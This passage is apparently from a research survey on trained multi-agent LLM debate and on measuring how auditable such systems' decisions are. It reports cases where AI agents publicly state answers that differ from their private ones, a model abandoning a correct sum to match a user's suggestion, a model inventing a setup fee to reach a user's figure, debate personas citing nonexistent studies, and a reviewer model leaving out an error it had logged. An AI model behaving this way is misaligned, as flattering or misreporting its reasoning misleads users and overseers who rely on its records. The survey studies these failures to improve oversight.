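In *ACC-Collab*, Estornell, Yao and colleagues (2024) trained an "actor", which answers questions, and a "critic", which gives it feedback, to work together towards the correct answer. To find useful training examples, they compared the agents' ordinary replies with replies written after a hint towards the right answer or a wrong one. They simulated another round of discussion several times from each reply to see how often it led to the right answer.

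Suppose an ordinary reply leads to the right answer in 40% of the simulations, and a reply written with a hint toward the correct answer does so in 70%. If the difference exceeds a set threshold, the program stores the two replies, and DPO trains the agent to prefer the second. Estornell and colleagues report that the trained pair of agents outperformed other multi-agent methods on a wide range of tasks. But because the method uses correct answers, a comparison with untrained agents cannot show whether the improvement comes from better teamwork or from extra training on the tasks.

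In *Multiagent Finetuning*, Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025) trained debaters without using known correct answers. Copies of one model debated each question, and the majority's final answer served as the label. Some copies then trained on their own first answers, keeping only those that matched the label. Others became critics and trained on exchanges in which a copy either switched to the majority's answer or held it throughout. Because each copy learned from its own responses, the copies grew less alike.

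The trained group did better than untrained copies using the same debate. It also did better than copies trained on the results of a plain majority vote, so extra training alone does not explain the gain. On contest mathematics, the group's accuracy rose over five rounds of training from 58.8% to 66.0% for Phi-3 and from 22.5% to 28.2% for Mistral 7B. A single model trained on debate results stopped improving after one round and then got worse. Subramaniam and colleagues attribute the difference to variety among the copies, which would make both voting and debate more useful.

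### Separating debate from practice

*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) allows a clearer comparison because its baseline is ordinary reinforcement learning on the same mathematics questions. The model first writes eight solutions to a question, and a program picks two of them. In the more successful version, one has the most common answer and the other has the second most common. The model reads both in random order and writes up to eight new responses. Each first solution and new response receives a reward of +1 or −1 based on an answer key, so the model learns both to solve the question and to choose between conflicting solutions.

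The table shows average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems. Five copies of the trained model answered each question, read one another's answers and revised once.

| Model | Training | Vote on first answers | Vote after debate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Ordinary | 32.8% | 33.6% | +0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Self-debate | 34.1% | 35.8% | +1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 52.8% | 52.9% | +0.1 |
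| Qwen3-4B | Self-debate | 54.2% | 57.7% | +3.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary | 54.2% | 53.6% | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-debate | 56.7% | 61.6% | +4.9 |

For Qwen3-8B, self-debate training raised accuracy after debate by 8.0 points. Better first answers account for 2.5 of those points, and a more useful exchange accounts for the other 5.5. For the smallest model, better first answers account for 1.3 of the 2.2 points gained. After ordinary training, debate had almost no advantage over voting, so the gains from the exchange are good evidence that the larger models learned something specific to debate. But self-debate training used up to twice as many responses per question, which may explain some of the improvement in first answers.

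The comparison also favours debate by giving it more computation, since five agents that each revise once write ten answers, while the vote uses only the first five. In a separate test, a vote among samples from the self-debate version of Qwen3-8B averaged 65.0%, compared with 61.6% for debate. That vote used 32 samples per question on three of the four sets and only four on the other, where it scored 88.4% and debate scored 88.2%. A vote among ten answers from the same trained model would be a fairer test of whether the debate is worthwhile.

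*Learning from Self-Debate* explains the gain by adding one term to the martingale model, in which agents only count answers and debate leaves their average belief unchanged. In the new model, each agent reads the others' answers and also gives answers extra weight based on its own assessment of the arguments, which the paper calls private critique. Debate helps if this assessment favours the right answer more strongly than the agent's existing belief does.

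The agent from the earlier example starts with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one. The three answers it reads add an expected 1.8 to the right answer and 1.2 to the wrong one, and its own critique adds 0.8 and 0.2. The weight on the right answer is now 5.6 out of 9, or 62.2%. If the critique had added 0.6 and 0.4, the agent's belief in the right answer would have stayed at 60%.

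Each round adds to the total weight, so later critiques move the belief less. The agents' answers also become more alike, which makes voting less useful. On three of the four sets of problems, accuracy rose in the early rounds and then fell, as this account predicts. Training therefore makes debate more useful, but long debates are still not worthwhile.

### Putting the debate inside one model

In *Mixture of Debaters*, Liang, Gong and colleagues (2026) try to get the benefit of debate without running several models. They freeze an existing model's weights and add many small trainable components, along with trained routers that choose which components to use as the model writes. In training, the model reads a question with several earlier responses, some right and some wrong, and learns to produce a correct answer. This teaches it to correct mistakes and to keep a right answer when other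 responses are misleading.

The table compares this design with prompted debate and with a more conventional set of trained components. MMMU and MMStar are sets of questions about images.

| Version | LLaVA 13B, MMMU | LLaVA 13B, MMStar | Qwen2.5-VL 3B, MMMU | Qwen2.5-VL 3B, MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35.0% | 41.1% | 53.1% | 56.3% |
| Prompted debate | 36.2% | 42.8% | 48.3% | 56.7% |
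| Conventional trained components | 37.3% | 43.4% | 48.0% | 56.9% |
| *Mixture of Debaters*, several rounds | 38.4% | 44.4% | 49.5% | 57.5% |

The new design beat prompted debate by 0.8 to 2.2 points in these tests, but beat trained conventional components by only 0.6 to 1.5. With LLaVA, its lead over prompted debate on MMMU shrinks by about half when the comparison model also has trained components. Every method left Qwen less accurate on MMMU than the original model. The saving in computation is much larger than the gain in accuracy. Liang and colleagues report that the new design used 87% fewer tokens and responded 3.7 times as fast as conventional multi-agent systems.

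## How auditability is defined and measured

A prompted debate or committee leaves a transcript of its arguments every time it runs, unlike a debate-trained model that answers alone. The transcript does not guarantee that an outsider can use it to check the decision.

### Six properties of an auditable decision

Auditability is how well someone who took no part in a group's decision can use the record to check how the group reached it and where it went wrong. It combines six properties, and each needs its own test.

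| Property | What an outsider can do | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Complete record | Read everything that affected the decision, including prompts, private answers and votes | Compare the saved record with what the program sent and received |
| Traceable claims | Follow each claim to its evidence | Open each citation and judge whether it supports the claim |
| Faithfulness | Trust that the stated reasons determined the answer | Change or remove a reason and see whether the answer changes |
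| Locatable errors | Find the step where a decision went wrong | Plant errors and count how many an auditor finds |
| Replay | Run the decision again under the same conditions | Give an outside team the materials and compare the results |
| Reviewer time | Finish the check in the time available | Time reviewers who reach the correct verdict |

Replaying a decision requires the exact prompts, model version, settings and order of messages. A single rerun may give a different answer even if nothing is wrong, so an outsider would need to rerun the decision many times and count how often each answer appears.

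A long transcript can record everything the agents wrote and still fail every other test of auditability. Wang and Yang give the example of a patient with high blood sugar on two tests. Agent A suggests the drug metformin and agrees with Agent B's reasoning. Agent B also supports metformin, citing the lab values and Agent A's analysis. The answer is right, but neither agent names a medical fact or guideline to justify it. If metformin were the wrong choice, no step would show where the mistake began. An auditor cannot tell whether either agent reasoned or simply copied, and cannot replay the exchange without the prompts and settings. Further rounds in the same style would not fix these problems.

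The six properties do not include correctness, because a committee can thoroughly document a wrong decision or reach a right answer that nobody can check.

### Whether agents that agree share their reasons

Agents can agree on an answer for incompatible reasons. In another of Wang and Yang's examples, three agents recommend atropine for a patient whose slow heartbeat is causing symptoms. Only one gives the correct reason, that the drug blocks M2 receptors. Another says it stimulates beta-1 receptors, and the third says it inhibits an enzyme.

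Wang and Yang's measure, Cross-Agent Reasoning Alignment (CARA), compares such explanations in four steps:

1. A program finds the majority answer and keeps only the agents that gave it. These agents form the agreement set. If no two agents agree, the question receives no score.
2. The program splits each explanation into steps, using numbered points or bullets where they exist and sentences otherwise.
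3. It compares every step of one explanation with every step of another. If a language model trained to detect contradictions gives a probability above 0.7, the pair scores −1. Otherwise the score is the cosine similarity of the two steps, which is close to 1 when their meanings are similar.
4. Each step keeps the score of its best match in the other explanation. The program averages these scores in both directions and over all pairs of agents, then rescales the result to run from 0 to 1.

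Wang and Yang also report the similarity scores alone and a contradiction rate, the share of steps whose best match is still a contradiction.

Suppose two of the atropine agents each write two steps. Their first steps both say that the slow heartbeat explains the symptoms, and have a similarity of 0.9. Their second steps give conflicting accounts of the drug and score −1. Every other pairing scores 0.5. The best match is 0.9 for each first step and 0.5 for each second step, because a loosely related step scores higher than a contradictory one. The average is 0.7, which rescales to 0.85, and the contradiction rate is zero. The published formula counts a step as a contradiction only if it conflicts with every step of the other explanation, so the rate can miss the conflict in the atropine example.

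Wang and Yang applied CARA to ordinary peer debate among three copies of Qwen 2.5 72B. The agents answered medical questions from MedQA (four options each) and MedThink-Bench (up to ten), read one another's answers and revised once.

| Measure | MedQA, before debate | MedQA, after | MedThink-Bench, before debate | MedThink-Bench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.801 | 0.787 | 0.801 | 0.769 |
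| Contradiction rate | 10.4% | 3.5% | 14.4% | 5.4% |
| Combined score | 0.895 | 0.892 | 0.896 | 0.881 |
| Questions with no majority | 0.4% | 15.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |

With debate, visible contradictions fell, but the explanations also became less similar, which Wang and Yang call the "consistency illusion". On MedQA, the debating group's combined score was not significantly lower than that of a group that voted without debating. On MedThink-Bench, it was lower by 0.3 standard deviations with Qwen and by 1.3 with Llama 3.3 70B, which answered only 100 questions. With Qwen, debate changed the accuracy of the majority answer by less than half a point.

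The fall in contradictions after debate may only reflect which questions were counted. About one question in seven had no majority after debate and was left out of the calculation, and these were probably the harder questions. If every missing question had a contradiction rate of 100%, the overall rates would be 18.2% and 18.8%, higher than for the group that only voted. Wang and Yang therefore advise reading the contradiction rate together with the share of missing questions.

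The finding of a lower combined score on MedThink-Bench is more reliable. Wang and Yang's worst-case check gives the missing questions a low score, which can only strengthen the finding. The finding would reverse only if those questions averaged about 0.98, which is implausible for difficult cases.

The prompts may explain part of the change. In the first round, the agents had to "think step by step", but the revision prompt requested only an answer in a fixed format, and some agents then gave no reasoning. Wang and Yang also compared the agents' explanations with key points written by medical experts. Independent agents covered 88.8% of these points and debating agents covered 80.2%, though shorter replies could also cause this drop.

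Agents can get a low CARA score even when their reasoning is compatible. Among the 50 lowest-scoring correct answers on MedQA after debate, 23 involved different but compatible lines of reasoning, and only 2 involved conflicting facts. Two sound, independent arguments for an answer are better evidence than one argument repeated, yet the repeated argument gets a higher CARA score. Agents that make the same mistake would also get a high score.

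CARA scores correlate only weakly with human judgement. Three medically trained annotators rated 50 pairs of explanations and agreed closely with one another, but their average ratings correlated with CARA at only 0.26. The 50 pairs covered a narrow range of scores, which tends to lower a correlation. Even so, pairs of agents that had chosen different answers scored between 0.83 and 0.95, about as high as many pairs that agreed. Researchers can use CARA to compare protocols over hundreds of questions, but they can learn little about one decision from a single score.

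### Expressed disagreement and changes of position

CARA does not measure whether an argument changed a committee member's mind. Qian tested this with 50 survey questions on political and social issues, tracking each member from its first answer to its last turn. With every reply, the member privately recorded how much it agreed with the message it was answering, which option it now chose, and a short paragraph stating its position. The other members saw only the reply. Qian analysed these debates in five layers.

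| Layer | How Qian measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A. Reported agreement | The member's own label for its reply | "Strongly agree" in 70.7–96.3% of friendly replies and 9.5–19.3% of hostile ones |
| B. Agreement in the text | A separate model rated the reply without seeing the label | Rating matched the label in 81.8–92.2% of replies |
| C. Change at each turn | The member's option before and after the turn | Changed in 4.1–5.2% of comparisons |
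| D. Strength of position | Probabilities from the two open models | Chosen option stayed close to certain |
| E. Change over the whole debate | The member's first and last options | Unchanged in 92.2–96.6% of comparisons |

The hostile instruction required members to test each position hard and not to agree without a substantive reason. It greatly changed what they wrote but had little effect on their choices. An auditor who sees many objections therefore cannot conclude that the members held different positions or reconsidered them. In one debate, for example, GPT-5.6 Terra and Inkling both rejected the claim that university matters more for boys than for girls. Terra criticized two of Inkling's reasons and Inkling accepted both corrections, but they never disagreed about the answer.

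Strong agreement with an objection was more informative. Members that strongly agreed with a peer that had just objected to their position switched options every time in committees built from one model or one model family, and 55% of the time in mixed committees. There were 20 or fewer such cases for each type of committee.

Forced opposition did not have the same effect. Qian secretly instructed one member of some mixed pairs to oppose the message it was answering. The share of partners that replied with mild disagreement rose from 25.7% to 76.0%, but the share that changed their option rose only from 6.4% to 7.7%.

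Layer D includes a test related to faithfulness. Qian showed a member either its peer's real argument or neutral filler of about the same length, then had it rate its own earlier position from 1 to 7. When both sides leaned towards disagreement, Qwen3.8-27B rated its position 6.74 on average after the filler and 5.81 after the argument. Inkling's average barely moved, from 6.97 to 6.84. Since only the incoming message differed, the drop shows that the argument affected Qwen's rating, but not which reasons determined its original choice.

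Giving an answer had a much larger effect than debating it. The option Qwen chose had an average probability of 45.9% before its own answer was in its context and 93.0% afterwards. When a member later holds firm, the reason may therefore be more that its earlier answer is in its context than that its case is strong.

None of the questions has a correct answer, so keeping a position was neither a success nor a failure. The figures for unchanged options also combine members that started in agreement, and so had little reason to change, with members that did not. On questions with correct answers, agents can change their verdicts much more readily, as Shu's panels did when they became almost unanimous after one exchange.

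### Private answers and public statements

Qian's private records show positions that the replies may hide. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing*, found a related gap in a protocol where agents compete for the next turn. Three agents each privately give an answer and a confidence score. A program lets the most confident agent speak, and that agent writes its public message in a separate call. The Argonne National Laboratory team audited 4,181 runs of this protocol on competition mathematics, using gpt-oss-120b for all three agents.

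In one run, the correct answer was 27. The agents, named Mira, Rowan and Talia, privately answered 27, 24 and 30, each with a confidence of 78 out of 100. The program broke the tie by giving Mira the turn, but Mira's public message gave the answer as 24. Someone reading only the public transcript would not know that Mira had privately given the right answer. The group recovered in the next round and returned 27.

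Jiang and colleagues examine three parts of this process separately: routing, calibration and commitment.

**Routing** is the choice of who speaks. Choosing the most confident agent was only slightly more accurate than choosing at random. The most confident agent's private answer was right in 49.7% of the cases compared, and a randomly chosen agent's in 49.0%. Even a perfect choice would have reached only 54.9%, because in most of the cases the most confident agent got wrong, no other agent had the right answer either. With Gemma-4-31B as the agents, following confidence was worse than choosing at random. On mathematics, it gave a right answer 36.2% of the time, compared with 47.4% for random choice.

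**Calibration** is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. The gpt-oss agents had an average confidence of 79.0% but were right only 51.8% of the time. Jiang and colleagues measure calibration with the expected calibration error, which they calculate by grouping answers by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose 60 answers have 90% confidence and 60% accuracy, while 40 have 50% confidence and 40% accuracy. The gaps are 30 and 10 points, so the expected calibration error is 22 points, or 0.22. For gpt-oss it was 0.278.

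A correction learned from other problems with known answers reduced the error to 0.008, but the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one stayed at 72%. For Gemma on mathematics, the uncorrected figure was 44%, below the 50% expected by chance. Confidence scores can therefore be accurate on average and still be useless for deciding which answers to check.

**Commitment** is whether the speaker publicly gives the answer that won the turn. The public answer differed from the private one in 20.4% of the 9,436 turns where both were readable. Because gpt-oss had judged whether many of these answers matched, Jiang and colleagues repeated the check with two Gemma models and found mismatches in 26% to 27%.

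Of the changed answers, 25.7% went from right to wrong and 17.4% from wrong to right. Over all turns, accuracy fell by 1.7 points between the private and public answers. In three other combinations of model and subject, it rose by 0.9 to 12.2 points. A change breaks the connection between why an agent received the turn and what it told the group, though the change is not necessarily a mistake. In 62.4% of the changes, the new answer had not appeared in any earlier public message or approved answer, so an auditor could not trace it to a visible source.

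Jiang and colleagues propose a "trace-audit card" on which developers would report these measurements. It covers:

- the protocol, models, number of agents and number of rounds;
- the prompts, or a statement that they are unavailable;
- the confidence scale, the rule for choosing a speaker and what that speaker can see;
- the rules for rejecting unreadable answers and deciding whether two answers match;
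- routing, calibration and commitment results, with the number of cases behind each;
- the source of the questions and, optionally, any overlap with the models' training data.

The paper's own card lists the exact prompts as unavailable, and the runs and code were not released with the paper. Readers can see what is missing but cannot replay a decision or recalculate the results. The card also describes average behaviour over thousands of runs, so a good card does not establish that any particular decision was sound.

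### Finding an error from the record

A more direct test is to give the record to an auditor and check whether they can find the mistake. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentAuditor, an automated auditor that searches for the points where agents' reasoning diverges.

Suppose two agents answer 560 to the chest-of-gems problem and one answers 595. All three work out that there are 140 rubies, but two then count 245 emeralds and the third counts 280. A program merges the shared steps and creates a branch where the emerald counts differ. Instead of reading three complete solutions, the auditor reads the steps before the split and a few steps from each branch, then chooses the branch with the better reasoning.

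Yang and colleagues trained the auditor on cases that contained both right and wrong branches, so that it would judge the reasoning rather than how many agents supported it. They tested it separately on cases where the majority was right and cases where only a minority was right.

| Method | School mathematics, majority right | School mathematics, only a minority right | Contest mathematics, majority right | Contest mathematics, only a minority right |
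|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Model judging the agents' answers | 89.6% | 6.7% | 83.3% | 72.7% |
| Model solving the problem again | 76.9% | 34.7% | 75.0% | 3.6% |
| AgentAuditor | 97.3% | 65.4% | 91.7% | 81.8% |

AgentAuditor recovered most of the right answers that a vote would have discarded, but also overturned a few correct majorities. Across four multi-agent designs and four sets of questions, it raised overall accuracy by about 3.2 points over voting. This gain is much smaller than the gain on questions where the right answer was outvoted, because most questions were not of that kind. The agents were small open models, and the gains shrank as the models became stronger.

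The auditor used 973 tokens per question, compared with 1,762 for the model judge and 2,046 for the model that solved the problem again. Organising a record around its disagreements therefore means an automated reader has much less text to process. Token counts are only a rough guide to human effort, because a short extract can take a person longer to understand than a full explanation.

This method can find an error only if the error makes the agents disagree. If all the agents make the same mistake, there is no branch to inspect. Yang and colleagues also score the auditor by its final answer, so a correct answer does not prove that the auditor identified the faulty step.

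### Tracing a failure through many agents

Failure attribution means working out which step or agent caused a failure. It is particularly hard when every agent's action looks reasonable by itself. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated office workflows, which are not debates but pose the same problem for an auditor. In one, a finance manager says he is personally inclined to support an 18% discount, which the pricing committee has not approved. A summary leaves out that limitation, a customer database then lists the request as reviewed, and the final email tells the customer that the discount has been approved.

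Ma and colleagues gave an automated auditor 100 records, 44 of which contained the failure that the workflow was designed to test. The auditor had to report where the failure began, how it spread, which rule it broke and what would prevent it, citing recorded steps. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it flagged all 44, though an auditor that flagged every record would do the same. It also reported problems in 33 of the other 56. Not all of these were false alarms, because a record can contain other failures, but someone would have to check each one.

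The format of the report affected how easily findings could be checked more than how many failures were detected. When Ma and colleagues simply asked the same model for a free-text audit, it still flagged 43 of the 44 failures, but only 42 of its 87 findings had citations that led to identifiable steps, compared with 80 of 81 in the structured format. Even with the instructions for the structured format, Grok 4.20 Reasoning flagged only 18 of the 44 failures.

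A stronger test of a diagnosis is to repair the supposed cause and run the workflow again. After changes guided by the auditor's findings, the original failures appeared in only 3 of 100 new runs. This is good evidence that the repairs addressed real causes, though new audits of those runs reported 30 other problems. The test requires replaying the workflow, which is impossible without the prompts, settings and code.

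### Whether the evidence supports the claim

A citation can lead to a real passage that does not support the claim attached to it. Ma and colleagues therefore check separately whether the cited passage exists and whether it supports the claim. In *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026), people made the second check on the output of a single model that reviews scientific papers. As the model reads, it keeps a log of claims, questions and notes, each linked to a section of the paper. Every strength or weakness in the final review must cite entries in this log, and a program rejects any that do not.

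Two human reviewers examined 120 points from reviews of 30 papers. The cited log entries supported 98.3% of the points, but only 87.2% of those entries accurately reflected the paper. Both conditions held for 84.2% of the points. Common mistakes included reading a number from the wrong row or column of a table and adding an explanation that was not in the paper. An auditor who compared the review only with the log would have missed most of these errors, so at least some checks have to use the original paper.

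Even a well-supported review can leave out the most important problem. Fang and colleagues also tested the model on 115 papers, each with one logical error that earlier researchers had inserted. The final reviews mentioned 27% of these errors, compared with 21% for the best competing method. In some cases the model had recorded the error in its log but left it out of the review. A reader who checked every citation in the review would miss such an omission, but might find it by reading the whole log.

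## Whether prompt-level protocols improve auditability

Transcripts are often hard to check because of how the agents write, and instructions can change how they write. A system message can require each agent to separate its claims, give a supporting fact for each, say whether it accepts a particular claim by another agent, and record its objections. Anyone who can edit a prompt can try this, even on a closed model. It is less clear whether these records help an outsider find mistakes or only look more orderly.

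### Claims, grounds and stances

The Grounded Debate Protocol, which Wang and Yang published in June 2026, has had the most detailed test. It is a new system message for three agents debating medical questions. Each step of an agent's reasoning must contain a CLAIM (a single statement that could turn out to be false) and a GROUND (a named medical fact, mechanism or guideline that supports the claim). In the second round, each agent adds a STANCE (AGREE, DISAGREE or EXTEND) on specific claims by the others, with a one-sentence reason. An agent that disagrees must name a ground of its own. The message also includes an instruction not to change answers simply because others disagree.

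The table shows how two agents might fill in these fields for the patient with a slow heartbeat if one of them was wrong about how atropine works.

| Field | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIM | Atropine will speed up this patient's heart | Atropine will speed up this patient's heart |
| GROUND | It blocks M2 receptors, through which the vagus nerve slows the heart | It stimulates beta-1 receptors |
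| STANCE | DISAGREE with B's explanation: adrenaline stimulates beta-1 receptors, but atropine does not | AGREE with A: blocking M2 receptors explains the effect, and beta-1 receptors do not |

Because each agent named a receptor, a reader can look up both and see which agent was wrong, even though both correctly recommended atropine. In an ordinary debate, the agents might have written only that atropine treats a slow heartbeat and that they agree.

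Wang and Yang compared ordinary and grounded debate using CARA, their measure of how closely agents' explanations match when the agents give the same answer. The table gives the results for Qwen 2.5 72B after one exchange.

| Measure | MedQA, ordinary | MedQA, grounded | MedThink-Bench, ordinary | MedThink-Bench, grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.787 | 0.912 | 0.769 | 0.914 |
| Contradiction rate | 3.5% | 9.8% | 5.4% | 12.7% |
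| Combined score | 0.892 | 0.952 | 0.881 | 0.953 |
| Questions with no majority | 15.2% | 0.4% | 14.2% | 0.4% |
| Accuracy | 84.2% | 81.4% | 41.5% | 39.1% |

Cohen's d expresses a gain as the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By this measure, the gains in the combined score were 1.43 and 1.62, and the gain for Llama 3.3 70B, which answered 100 questions from MedThink-Bench, was 1.99. If the scores followed bell curves, an average grounded debate would score higher than 92% to 98% of ordinary ones. The effect sizes are this large partly because CARA scores vary little from question to question. The protocol required no extra model calls and only slightly longer output.

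The higher contradiction rate may help auditors, because they can investigate a stated contradiction. In one grounded debate about a patient in shock from blood loss, two agents wrote that blood vessel resistance falls, when it actually rises. Both corrected themselves and chose the right treatment. In looser prose, the mistake might never have appeared. However, agents that voted without debating had contradiction rates of 10.8% and 16.1%, so grounded debate mainly avoided the drop that follows ordinary debate, rather than revealing more contradictions than independent answers do.

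Compared with independent voting, accuracy fell by 2.4 points on both sets of questions with Qwen and by 6.0 points with Llama. None of these changes was significant, but all three were losses, and a test on 100 questions could easily miss a real loss of several points. Wang and Yang do not claim that the protocol improves accuracy, and their results do not rule out a small loss.

### Whether the measure rewards the format

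CARA gives high scores to explanations that resemble one another, and the protocol makes every agent write in the same form. The gains might therefore come from the format rather than from better agreement about the medicine. Wang and Yang give four replies to this objection.

Wang and Yang first separate the effect of the format from that of the debate. On MedQA, asking for claims and grounds without any exchange raised the score by 0.62 standard deviations, while the exchange with stances added 1.51. They conclude that most of the gain comes from agents engaging with one another's arguments. However, an agent that must respond to a specific claim has to repeat some of its wording. Wang and Yang write that such a response "necessarily shares reasoning vocabulary" with the others, so some of the 1.51 gain could come from this repetition.

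Their second reply is that grounded debaters covered 85.6% of the medical experts' key points, which did not follow the format. This was 5.4 percentage points more than ordinary debaters covered. It is better evidence because an agent does not match an expert's reasoning merely by repeating another agent's words. But agents that never debated covered even more, and the grounded debaters had covered 88.2% before their exchange. The protocol therefore reduced the loss of coverage caused by debating but did not eliminate it.

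The third reply is that GPT-4o rated the reasoning in grounded debates as better aligned, with an average of 4.86 out of 5 compared with 4.50 for ordinary debates. The averages cover 28 pairs of explanations from grounded debates and 22 from ordinary ones. The two sets were not matched by question, so differences between the questions could explain some of the gap. The medically trained annotators did not know which protocol had produced the explanations they rated, but Wang and Yang did not report their ratings separately for each protocol. Separate ratings would have answered the objection more directly.

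Finally, they deleted the words CLAIM, GROUND and STANCE from the transcripts and recalculated the scores. The effect shrank by only 6% to 10%, so the labels explain little of it. They did not remove the numbered steps, the words AGREE and DISAGREE, or the pattern of following every claim with a supporting fact.

None of the replies addresses the difference in revision prompts. Ordinary debaters had to give only an answer when revising, whereas grounded debaters had to write out their reasoning again. Requiring a full explanation in both rounds of ordinary debate might have closed part of the gap.

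Greater similarity between agents' reasoning is not always desirable. Among the 50 lowest-scoring correct answers on MedQA, cases of different but compatible reasoning fell from 23 after ordinary debate to none after grounded debate. Wang and Yang count this as removing a severe failure, but it may leave an auditor with less independent support for a diagnosis. Grounded debate also removed all 11 cases in which an agent had joined the majority without giving reasoning, which is a clearer improvement.

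### Grounds without sources

A ground names a fact but does not link to a source, so the model may recall the fact wrongly or invent it. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics* describes ADEPT, a system in which a committee of six personas debates a hospital's rules for sharing scarce ventilators and then holds a secret ballot. ADEPT saves every prompt, reply and vote so that others can trace the decision, but the personas sometimes cited studies that do not exist.

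ADEPT also shows that readers can easily infer too much from a complete record. Its creator ran the debate with two panels that differed in two members. Both chose the same policy by four votes to two, but the intensive-care nurse supported it only on the panel with a legal adviser, who had warned about the legal risks of withdrawing a ventilator. The adviser may have changed the nurse's vote, but each panel debated only once, so the difference could also be chance. Only repeated runs could distinguish between these explanations.

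Stances can also be inaccurate. In Wang and Yang's example of their protocol, Agent A disagrees with a recommendation of insulin that it attributes to Agent B, but B answers metformin and writes that it is reaffirming that answer. The example omits the first round, so readers cannot tell whether B ever recommended insulin. Readers may be unable to check even a correctly filled-in field without the earlier messages.

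### Checking every possible answer

An auditor may also want to know why a model rejected the alternatives. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Output Discipline Sets the Floor*, describe a protocol from October in which a single model tests each possible answer against each piece of evidence. The table applies the method to a car that will not start.

| Possible cause | The headlights are bright | The engine turns but does not fire | The fuel gauge reads empty | Result |
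|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat battery | Oppose | Oppose | Irrelevant | Rejected |
| Faulty starter motor | Irrelevant | Oppose | Irrelevant | Rejected |
| Empty fuel tank | Irrelevant | Support | Support | Kept |

A candidate survives if more evidence supports it than opposes it and the most important evidence supports it. If the model rejects fewer than half of the candidates, it must re-examine the evidence. Otherwise, it gives the best-supported survivor in a fixed one-line format. An auditor who doubts the conclusion can dispute a single cell without working through a long explanation.

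Liu and colleagues tested the protocol on 200 cases from traditional Chinese medicine. The model chose from ten options, and expert annotators supplied the correct answers. The score is the number of correct choices divided by the sum of correct answers and wrong choices. For example, a model that picks one of two correct answers and one wrong answer scores 1/3. The table shows the results for naming the patient's syndrome.

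| Model | Cases answered without the protocol | Score without the protocol | Score with the protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 99.5% | 0.481 | 0.365 |
| Qwen3-32B | 100% | 0.551 | 0.464 |
| Kimi K3 | 99.5% | 0.496 | 0.576 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62.5% | 0.443 | 0.537 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.5% | 0.289 | 0.556 |

The protocol helped models that often failed to produce an answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash often ran out of tokens while still reasoning, and the protocol got it to finish. In the 43 cases where it had always finished without the protocol, its score fell from 0.866 to 0.781 with it. The protocol runs also had a larger token allowance, but the gain persisted in cases where the model had finished within the smaller one.

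Over three unstructured runs, Kimi K3 almost always answered, but its average score ranged from 0.245 to 0.636. With the protocol, the standard deviation between runs fell from 0.218 to 0.007. A vote among the unstructured runs scored 0.631, higher than the protocol, but produced no table to audit.

Liu and colleagues therefore recommend the full protocol for models that are unreliable at finishing, following the format or giving consistent results, and for those whose reliability is unknown. For reliable models, they recommend a lighter version that keeps the safety checks, takes factual answers directly from a database and gives the conclusion on one line. The one-line format fits poorly with their own results. When they imposed only the list of candidates and the one-line format on Qwen3-4B, a model that already answered reliably, its score fell from 0.481 to 0.240, so developers should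 test even the lighter version before adopting it.

The evidence table is the part most useful to an auditor, but removing it from the full protocol changed Qwen3-4B's score by less than 0.03, which was not significant. Its value therefore has to come from the checking it makes possible. Liu and colleagues have some evidence of this. Using their failure log, they traced an insomnia-related answer for a child with kidney disease to notes written for insomnia, which identified a specific file to move. But they were inspecting their own system, and no expert in traditional Chinese medicine has reviewed its outputs.

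They also used an adapted version to find planted errors in arithmetic problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash checked each equation for consistency before solving the problem. It caught 1,944 of 2,165 altered equations and wrongly flagged 9 of 133 sound ones. Counting responses that the scoring program could not read as misses lowers the detection rate from 90% to 79%. On problems the model could normally solve, its accuracy was 99.6% with this check, compared with about 96% when the prompt only told it to correct any misinformation. This shows that a structured check can find errors, at least when a model does the checking and arithmetic can determine whether an equation is wrong.

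### A second model as auditor

Few people have time to read every record, so a model may have to do much of the auditing. *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) tests an auditor that does not know the right answer and checks only whether the written steps support the conclusion. In one arithmetic problem, a model correctly worked out that 20 + 25 = 45, then answered 50 to match a user's suggestion. The auditor pointed out the mismatch, and the model returned to 45.

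In tests on 500 such problems, confident but wrong suggestions lowered the accuracy of six models by 4.0 to 8.8 percentage points. A firmly worded audit then raised it by 2.6 to 6.4 points. The tests compared the audited answer with a single unaudited one, so asking the models to try again might have produced some of this gain.

The audit can also lead a model to invent reasons. In a problem about property fees, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had correctly calculated that the total exceeded the budget by $9,500. In a politely worded audit, it was then given the user's figure of $11,403 and asked whether a setup fee might be missing. The model reached that figure by adding a setup fee that was not in the problem, so the final record accounted for every dollar but included an invented reason.

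On 1,000 questions about cause and effect, the auditor detected 77% to 91% of errors, depending on which model had answered. About half of the detected errors remained after the models revised their answers, and the models abandoned 21% to 32% of their correct answers. An auditor's objections are therefore more useful as points for someone to investigate than as automatic corrections.

The choice of auditor also affected the conclusions. When GPT-4o judged Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses, Claude appeared to accept good criticism and resist bad criticism. When the stronger GPT-5.2 judged the same responses, Claude appeared to give in to both. In a further 51 cases, no form of audit led any of the models to the right answer. Their reasoning was orderly and supported the conclusion, but it rested on the same mistaken assumptions, which an audit cannot detect if it only checks whether the steps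 support the conclusion.

### Proposals for standard records

Each of these protocols produces its own kind of record, which makes it hard to build tools that work with all of them. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, July 2026) proposed a common format. A TRACE record contains the claim, the kind of reasoning it requires, the evidence, the tests applied, what failed, what is still missing and the verdict. The format's main rule is "no durable state change without a record", so a system may not save a memory or approve a plan until it has written the record.

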